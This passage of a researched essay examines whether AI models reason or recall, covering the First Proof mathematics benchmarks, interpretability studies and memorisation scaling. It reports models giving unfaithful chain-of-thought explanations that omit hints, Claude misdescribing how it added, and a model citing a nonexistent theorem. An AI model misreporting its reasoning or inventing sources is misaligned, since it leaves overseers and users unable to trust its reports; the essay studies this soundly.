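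In the group's trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly answered only two of the ten questions, numbers 9 and 10. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. The model's proof differed from his, but he thought that a model that found the earlier paper would have an advantage.

Tamara Kolda's question 10 asked for an efficient way to do a large calculation on incomplete data. The best answer was faster than hers and contained an idea she had not thought of. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda recalls that the two models' solutions were so similar that she suspected a common source. She searched and found the main idea in a published paper that neither model had cited. Although her own answer was unpublished, a model could put together a better one from published material.

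By contrast, the models got Question 1 wrong, even though it was the only question with a leaked answer. Its author, Martin Hairer, had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his website. A model found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof.

Several other failures looked like those on the altered riddles. Question 3 required a random process that would settle into certain probabilities but was not defined using them. The models' best attempt used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that defines the process using those same probabilities. Other attempts replaced the objects in the question with similar, better-known ones that already had a published solution. Question 2 required a single object that worked for all cases, but some attempts found a different object for each case, which is an easier problem with a well-known solution.

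### Why the public attempts were hard to judge

The companies reported better results. Google DeepMind ran two versions of its research agent Aletheia, which is built on Gemini, and submitted answers to six of the ten questions. Neither version returned an answer to the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that, according to most of the experts they consulted, at least one version solved each of the six.

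OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist initially thought six of the proofs were probably correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at at least five and withdrew the claim for question 2. If both companies' later assessments are right, their systems together solved eight of the ten, all except 1 and 3.

It is less clear how much of this the models did alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that a model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They also asked models to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The First Proof rules forbade human mathematical ideas, but even a request to clarify one step can point to a weakness in the proof, and choosing which step to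 ask about takes expertise.

Feng and colleagues did not intervene while Aletheia worked, and they emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. But they used their own expertise to choose between the two versions' answers. On question 7, for example, one version's proof was correct and the other's had a critical flaw. A user without that expertise would have had two confidently stated proofs and no way to tell which was correct.

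The experts did not always agree on what counted as correct, either. Five of the seven who read Aletheia's answer to question 8 accepted it. None of them found an error, and they largely agreed about which steps were sketchy, but they disagreed about whether adding the missing detail would count as a minor revision at a journal.

### The second batch

First Proof designed its next test to remove these doubts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. This time the organisers ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. They admitted only publicly available models and programs built on them. Nature described it as the first test of its kind to combine research-level questions, absence from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

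Before the test, the problems' authors tried them on several leading models under an agreement that the companies would not retain any data. As a result, the organisers discarded two candidates that followed quickly from published results. Gilbert, who contributed a problem, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models could not search the web in these trials, so they may have missed other such results. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems, but the organisers could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available under a no-retention agreement.

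The final test took place between 28 May and 1 June. Thirty specialists then graded the anonymous solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A referee judged that a proof needed only minor revisions if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without a further check. A proof needed major revisions if the strategy might work but the repair would take significant effort.

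| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the top two grades count as passes, ProofCouncil passed six of the ten problems, the UCLA system and ChatGPT five each, and Momus one. Seven had a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil has no grade for problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI's end, but it might well have passed, since its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

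### What the solutions owed to published work

Schwartz contributed problem 2, a variation on his Möbius band theorem. The solver had to allow maps that shrink some edges of triangles and lengthen others, whereas the original theorem is about paper that bends without stretching. He designed the problem so that nobody could apply his published result directly. He wrote that someone who didn't know his solution might work on the problem for years, while a good graduate student who did know it could solve the problem fairly quickly.

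Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof to the new setting. Two of them copied his notation, including the labels T, B, D and H, without citing his paper, which makes the approximate retrieval unusually easy to see. But every step of the translation had to be mathematically correct, and ProofCouncil's answer to the other half of the problem included a construction that surprised the referees. If this counts as retrieval, then systems can use retrieval to do work that would take a trained mathematician some time.

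Problem 5 asked whether an equation with random noise could settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it could not, using a different approach from the human solution and reaching a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. It used a published lemma, but in a different way from the human authors, who had taken four to five weeks. Most mathematicians would call this reasoning if a person had done it, and it is hard to see why using the lemma should change that.

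The results also show why it is useful to separate novelty from difficulty. Problem 7 concerned a mathematical object that its author believed to be completely new, but it was not very hard, since he and his colleagues had found a counterexample after a few hours. All four systems solved it, and it was the only problem Momus solved. Problem 4 drew partly on existing techniques, but its central idea was new, and no system solved it. ChatGPT's attempt cited a theorem almost identical to what it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

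### How much work the checking took

Journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. First Proof brought its referees together at Harvard for two days and paid them. Even so, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Moskowitz that a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check (*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*).

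The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hard ones. This can mislead readers, because detail in a human proof usually suggests that the author was careful throughout. ChatGPT's rejected solution to problem 5 used a published result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, in the technical sense. The organisers noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. On problem 8, referees spent a long time on a claim that ProofCouncil had presented as a known fact. They decided that it was probably true but had no published proof, and that proving it would take substantial work.

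Software does not yet remove the need for this work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an automated checker that examined Aletheia's two proofs of question 7 from the first batch. In three runs, it failed to validate the sound one. The checker often stalled on conventions that specialists leave unstated, such as the assumption that the groups in question are "linear".

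### The third batch

First Proof ran its third test between 2 and 5 October 2026, on ten more unpublished problems, now with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and wrong answers lost points, so a system could score higher by not answering. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including GPT-6 Astra, a new version of ProofCouncil built mainly on Astra, and a system that uses Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

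First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every solution from the Kimi system contained major errors. Each of the ten problems had at least one correct solution. The announcement says ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before, which appears to credit it with the one it missed in June because of OpenAI's errors. The next batch is due in January 2027.

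These results help assess whether the jumps on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 came from training aimed at those formats. Astra, the model that nearly completed both, also solved most of a set of new problems that required proofs instead of final answers. Practice at giving short answers would not obviously teach a model to write proofs. In First Proof's own trials, public models solved two problems in February. OpenAI's best public model solved five in June and seven in October, while the permitted length of the human proofs more than doubled.

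Ten problems is a small sample, however. A system that could solve 60% of such problems on average would score from four to eight about nine times in ten, so the rise from five to seven could easily be chance. The rise from two to seven is harder to attribute to chance, though the problems differed each time. Developers may also be training models to write proofs that satisfy referees. That would be a smaller worry than training for short answers, because mathematicians do prove well-defined statements as part of their work. The organisers stress that this is only one part, and First Proof does not test whether a model can choose a good question or invent a useful concept.

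The attribution scores may be the most useful ones for judging retrieval. When a solution cites the results it relies on, a referee can see how much the model added to them. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions but only four of Astra's. The main idea of a poorly cited solution may still be original, but anyone who wants to check will have to search the literature, as Kolda did.

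## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

A model can use a source without citing it, so a proof's citations don't fully show how the model found it. More generally, two different processes can give the same answers to every question a tester asks, as the school method of addition and the three-column shortcut do on nearly all random sums. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in how a model was trained, in its internal calculations and in the text it writes before answering. Most of this work requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders have done it on small open models and companies have done it on their own models.

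### Tracing an answer to training documents

The counterfactual measure of memorisation compares models trained with and without a document, which means training hundreds of them. An influence function estimates much the same thing for one finished model. It calculates how the model's parameters would shift if a document x had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a particular answer:

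I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇ marks how each changes with the parameters θ. H describes how the overall training error curves as the parameters change. The score is high if learning from the document changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions were simple, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

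For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas each factual question depended on largely separate documents.

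Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, rather than retrieving answers. The researchers could search only a sample of the training data, so the models might have retrieved answers from rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained documents with steps needed for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank among the most influential.

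That argument has a gap, because a step such as 3 × 7 = 21 occurs in so many documents that no single document would have much influence even if the model had memorised the step. The slope questions are better evidence, since few documents will contain the same pair of points. Even there, some of the shared influence came from how documents set out their steps, not from the method itself.

### The order in which a model learns

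Researchers can also follow a model through training to see what it learns first. Jian and Manning (2026) did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in *Humans and transformer LMs*. They found that the model distinguished classes of verbs before it learned how individual verbs are used. For example, it began to treat "give" and "sell" differently from "go" and "walk" before it treated "give" differently from "sell". This suggested that the model learned something abstract before it learned the details. A simple program that counted words in the same training text showed the opposite order.

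Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that can do nothing but memorise. Each learner keeps a separate tally of the words that follow each verb, and what it records about one verb never affects another. It estimates the probability that word t follows verb v as

P(t | v) = (count of t after v + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words it has seen after that verb and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words. The number k sets how firmly the learner keeps to its starting assumption that every word is equally likely. If k is 0.001, seeing a word once raises its estimated probability from 0.1% to about 50%. If k is 1, seeing it once raises the probability only to about 0.2%.

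With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of the simulations. With k at 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of them, and differences between individual verbs in 17%. A learner with no abstract knowledge can therefore produce the learning curve that Jian and Manning took as a sign of abstraction. This is partly because of the tests they used. The test for classes only checks whether verbs are closer to their own class than to the other one, so it can detect very small differences. The test for individual verbs requires the differences to exceed a fixed size, which a cautious learner takes longer to reach.

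These learners are not language models, and Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim that GPT-2 only memorises. Their result weakens one argument for abstraction, but a test with new verbs would still distinguish memorisers of this kind from models that generalise, because a memoriser could not predict which words follow a verb that was not in its training data.

Knowledge of particular items and general knowledge may not be separable in a neural network at all. For example, learning how people use "give" partly involves learning what it has in common with "sell". If both kinds of knowledge are in the same parameters, attempts to find memory in one place and reasoning in another may have only limited success.

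### A direction for reasoning

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) averages these states over questions that call for reasoning, then subtracts the average over questions that call for recall. If each state had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, 2) for recall, the result would be (4, 0), and the two kinds of question would differ on average only in the first number. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction works the same way and gives a direction along which the two groups differ.

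To sort the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, required. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction correlated with its rating at 0.84. The researchers then pushed the states of four small models along the direction while the models answered. On questions that called for reasoning, a push towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Pushing the other way improved accuracy on questions that called for recall.

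Hong and colleagues also compared results on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with altered details. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a very slight push even raised accuracy a little on GSM8K. They suggest that GSM8K had leaked into the training data and that the models partly answered it from memory. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. One of the four models, OLMo 2, has public training data, so someone could check it for GSM8K problems.

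They also collected 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. After they moved the states to the side that matched, accuracy rose from 0% to 21%. This is less impressive than it looks, because they had chosen only questions that the model got wrong, so changing its answers could not have lowered the score.

The labels are also a problem, because GPT-4o rated what each question seemed to require, not what the model did to answer it. A direction that separates the two groups may only separate questions that look like mathematics from questions that look like trivia. Nabi (2026) checked this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* with 400 questions and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction sorted mathematical from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier using only the words in the questions reached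 96%.

Nabi then repeated the measurement on a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. One direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it was a different direction. The angle between the old and new directions was about 63 degrees, based on an average cosine of 0.45 across the layers. The two are still related, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. But anyone using such a direction to monitor a model would need to measure it again after each round of training. This is one researcher's work on one model, and Nabi tested each direction only on the version of the model it came from.

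### Removing weights that few examples use

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried to separate memory from reasoning in a model's weights, the parameters that make up most of the network. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a particular direction. The curvature is high for a single memorised passage because a small change to the weights can spoil the recitation, but such a change affects hardly any other text.

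Suppose that changing the weights in one direction adds 10 to the error on one passage in 10,000 and nothing to the rest, which raises the average error by 0.001. Changing them in another direction adds 0.1 to the error on every passage, which raises the average by 0.1, or 100 times as much. When error is averaged over a large body of text, directions that support memorised passages therefore look flat compared with the curved directions that many passages share.

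In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated these averages for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components from three of its layers. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% before the edit to 3.4% after it. For a set of historical quotations not used to calculate the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities declined much less.

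| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights in this model. The losses in mathematics are harder to interpret. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The original and edited models wrote the same steps, but the edited one added the three numbers and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or calculated with precise components that few other tasks use.

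They cannot easily distinguish these because flatness measures how widely the model uses a component, not whether it stores a memory. A general but rarely needed procedure would look flat, and a very common memory might not. Their results for facts fit this. The model presumably memorised both rare and common types of fact, but accuracy on the rarest type, such as who runs a particular company, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

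The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account of the work, describes the method as not yet mature and sometimes heavy-handed. Goodfire does not know where advanced mathematics would fall on this scale in a more capable model.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual answers in much more detail, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or swapped features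 in the original model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other calculated the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

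The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but nothing in the traced calculation resembled it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately acquired its own way of adding.

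The path for the last digit relies on a stored table, but so does the school method. Both of Claude's paths depend on the particular numbers, so this is reasoning in the broad sense, even though Claude described it wrongly. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside explicit sums, when Claude predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and the year in a journal citation. The journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the correct year was 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A model that had only memorised whole sums would not be expected to use the same component in such different places.

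Recall and reasoning can also happen in parallel. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin, but it also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although a reader could not have detected it from the word "Austin" alone.

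This method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those, they traced only a small part of the model's computation. In one medical example, a patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared the likely diagnoses.

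Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, somewhat like moving the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circular representations.

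Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a real shortcut much like the imaginary three-column one. The models they studied look only one digit ahead to decide what to carry. When adding two numbers, this leaves the carry uncertain only if the digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time with random digits. With four numbers, the columns further right can contribute a carry of up to 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. Consistent with this, Baeumel and colleagues report that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

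### Whether the written steps show the computation

Few people can trace a model's features, but anyone can read a chain of thought if the developer shows it. Nwadike and colleagues, who define reasoning as a kind of search, want evaluators to judge the steps because a model may have reached a correct answer without any. A reader may want to know whether the steps are valid or whether they produced the answer. Validity is usually enough for a mathematical proof, since a sound proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. But predicting how the model will do on the next problem requires knowing what produced the answer.

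Written steps can be strong evidence of recall, as with GPT-5.2's "edit_only" parameter and Gemini 3 Deep Think's ARC colours, but they are weaker evidence of reasoning. A chain of thought that looks like careful reasoning may only imitate it, like Claude's account of how it added. DeepSeek scored only the final answer when training R1, so the training did not reward R1 for describing its computation accurately.

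Several experiments have tested whether models' explanations leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may well differ for current ones.

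When a model's written reasoning leaves out the hint, the rest of the text may still have contributed to the answer. The questions in these experiments were short enough for a model to choose an option without writing anything, so it had little need for the text. On a longer problem, a model may have to write down partial results. GPT-5 chose much better chess moves when it reasoned more, which shows that extra text can matter a great deal, but not that the text accurately describes how the model chose the move.

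A more direct test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes, as in a perturbation test. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so how much it depended on the written steps varied by task. Outsiders can seldom repeat this test on the leading commercial models because their raw chains of thought are private.

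## Why the judgement gets harder as models and training data grow

Because outsiders can seldom look inside the leading commercial models, they mostly have to judge them by their answers. Kambhampati's remark that reasoning gets harder to tell from memorising as question banks grow suggests that answers will become a poorer guide. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Larger bodies of training text contain equivalents of more questions.
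2. Larger models retain more of those equivalents.
3. The failures that would expose recall become rarer and harder to find.
4. Nobody outside the company that developed a model can inspect its training data.

If all four are true, a correct answer from a newer, larger model is weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

### How much one correct answer is worth

Suppose a tester is choosing between two descriptions of a model. It may be a pure recaller, which answers correctly whenever an equivalent of the question was in its training data and never otherwise. Or it may be a reasoner, which gets 90% of questions right whether or not it has seen them. Let c be the probability that an equivalent was in the training data. A correct answer then favours reasoning by the ratio

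P(correct | reasoner) / P(correct | recaller) = 0.9 / c

If c is 0.05, the ratio is 18, and a tester who started out 50% sure that the model is a reasoner should now be about 95% sure. If c is 0.76, the ratio is about 1.2, and the tester should move only from 50% to 54%. (0.76 is the share of CodeForces problems for which researchers found a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.) If c is above 0.9, a correct answer slightly favours recall, because a recaller would then answer correctly more often than a reasoner.

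This is only an illustration, since real models both recall and solve, and they also forget. If a model can recall an equivalent it has seen with probability r, the ratio becomes 0.9/(cr). In Singh's experiments with unguessable answers, Gemma 4 31B recalled only about 14% of the answers in one set, although each had appeared 64 times in its training data. With r at 0.14 and c at 0.76, the ratio is about 8.5, so a correct answer would still be fairly good evidence of reasoning. Approximate retrieval lowers the ratio, because a model that can adapt related material will also answer some questions that have no equivalent in its training data.

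In this formula, more training data weakens the evidence by raising c, and a larger model weakens it by raising r. But the ratio measures only how much one answer should change the tester's confidence. If larger models are also more likely to reason, a tester could be right to start out more confident that a larger model is reasoning, even though each correct answer adds less to that confidence.

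### Whether more text covers more questions

The Pile, a public collection that researchers used to train several of the models discussed below, contains about 207 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 70 times as many. If a new collection includes everything in the old one, c cannot fall. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) calls contamination "highly likely" at the scale of modern training, but it cites earlier work for this and did not measure it.

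How quickly c rises is much less clear. The CodeForces figure describes one model's data, so it cannot show how c changes as a collection grows. The rate must also depend on the type of question. Years ago, c was probably already close to 1 for standard programming exercises. For random sums of two ten-digit numbers, it will stay close to zero however much text developers collect. The premise is most convincing for public benchmarks, because people keep discussing, translating and adapting the questions after publication.

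### How memorisation changes with model size

The best-known measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters the openings of passages from the Pile. A passage counted as memorised if the model's most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorised share by 19 percentage points.

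To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a passage continues, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from memory. In a random sample of the Pile, where few passages are repeated, the largest model completed only 7% of passages when given a long opening, and the smallest completed 4%.

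The largest model also completed more passages when given a longer opening. It completed 33% of the repeated-passage sample after 50 tokens and 65% after 450. A tester who used only short openings would therefore have missed about half of what the model could recite.

A comparison with Meta's OPT models shows that memorisation depends on more than model size. Meta trained OPT on text that overlapped with the Pile, but removed duplicates first. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, despite being more than 500 times larger. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or small differences in content, because they had no access to OPT's training text.

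Later work on other models also found that memorisation grows with size. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The number of fully memorised passages rose with model size, but more slowly above 2.8 billion parameters, and most of the text was not memorised. In the small test models of *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), adding layers increased memorisation and adding training data reduced it. The two kinds of growth in the argument therefore have opposite effects on memorisation. More data makes it more likely that a question has an equivalent in the training text, but less likely that the model has memorised any particular passage.

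### What a model has room to store

Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Applying the estimate to Llama 3.1 is a very large extrapolation, so it gives only a rough idea of how much that model can store.

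| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits | 1.5 × 10¹² bits |
| Training text, at 1 bit per token | 1.5 × 10¹³ bits | 1.5 × 10¹³ bits |
| Largest share of the text it could store | 0.2% | 10% |
| MATH test set, at 17 bits per token | 2.4 × 10⁷ bits | 2.4 × 10⁷ bits |
| Share of capacity the test set would take up | 0.08% | 0.002% |

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics whose 5,000 test problems, with their solutions, total about 1.4 million tokens. The comparison assumes that the training text takes one bit per token to store, which would be extremely good compression, and that the benchmark takes 17, which is enough to pick each token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 with no compression. Even with these assumptions favouring the training text, neither model could store more than a tenth of its training text, while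 either could store the whole benchmark in less than a thousandth of its capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits depends on how researchers measure it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier studies. Even at the lowest of these values, MATH would take up less than 0.4% of the smaller Llama model's capacity.

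### Whether limited storage forces models to generalise

Defenders of the view that models reason can use the same calculation to argue that a model that cannot store its training text can predict it well only by learning rules that cover many passages. More text per parameter should then mean more generalisation. Morris and colleagues found some support for this when they trained small models on increasing amounts of real text. The models began to improve on unseen text only once the training data exceeded their capacity. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for each item has to share information between items.

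In a more extreme example, Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained tiny models on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7, such as 5 + 7. A model with about 1,500 parameters got the missing ones right in all 40 attempts, but models with between 5,000 and 10 million parameters never did. When trained to memorise 50 capital cities, the smallest model learned only 8%, while the larger ones learned them all.

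The small model had not learned arithmetic, however. On problems with numbers up to 19, it solved none of the new additions and fewer than 5% of the new subtractions. When the researchers trained the models on sums and capitals together, no model of any size solved the four missing problems. With so few test cases, the experiment is better read as an example of how limited storage can favour learning a rule than as evidence about large models.

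The order in which models learn also fits the idea. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Pythia did much of its memorising early in training, before or while its basic grammar was improving. But this order does not prove that a lack of space caused the change from memorising to generalising.

A more important limit to this reply is that a model short of space still does best to memorise what recurs often and use rules for the rest. Famous puzzles and popular benchmark questions recur often and take up almost no room. A shortage of space is therefore a good reason to expect reasoning on unusual questions, but not on the well-known ones that testers tend to use.

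### What copies of a benchmark do to larger models

Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly on the test as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their accuracy jumped almost to the maximum. For the same number of copies, larger models gained more, as measured by how well they predicted the official solutions.

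All of this was recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens also revealed the recall. A setting that halved accuracy in lightly contaminated models reduced it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones, because one unusual token could stop the model from reproducing a memorised solution.

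The number of copies needed will not apply to commercial models. A hundred copies of MATH come to 140 million tokens, which is about 2% of the training text of the largest of these models but would be about 0.001% of Llama 3.1's. Training longer on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, and a 93-million-parameter model lost the advantage from them more readily than a 34-million-parameter one.

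Rewording a problem may also be less effective at exposing recall in a larger model. The smaller models could not do competition mathematics, so they had no skill to apply to a reworded problem. The much larger Olmo 3 improved after training on murder mysteries with the same clues in new stories, and the models in Singh's experiments kept much of their gain when the tasks were paraphrased. If size explains the difference, larger models can learn from equivalent problems that look less alike, and a simple change of wording will expose less of their recall. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that size is the reason.

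### Whether failures become harder to find

Rare failures take many questions to find. If a model fails on 5% of questions of some kind, a tester who picks such questions at random needs about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. The tester then has to interpret each failure, since it may be only a slip.

A tester who suspects a particular weakness can do much better than that. In Python, "len" gives the length of a list and "print" displays text, but a single line of code can swap the two names. After that line, a correct program must use "print" wherever it would normally use "len". Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, applied swaps like this to 1,000 functions from public code. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the usual code, which was now wrong, and to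 the corrected code.

Every model in this test preferred the wrong code, which had the more familiar form. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models preferred it more strongly. Salesforce's CodeGen models hardly changed with size, and Google's FLAN-T5 models showed no clear pattern. OpenAI's Codex models improved with size, but the test included only two of them. When the researchers asked chat models to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's larger model did better than its smaller one, though neither got more than 18% right.

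This is evidence for the second premise and against the third. The larger models relied more on familiar forms, which made their failure easier to see once someone had thought of the test.

Newer results suggest that training matters more than size alone. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) found that GPT-4o mini chose the right code 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 nano to 14.35% but barely helped GPT-4o mini. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test. This result does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because R1 is also a large model and the test had been public for two years, but it does show that the 2023 failure was not a permanent feature of large language models.

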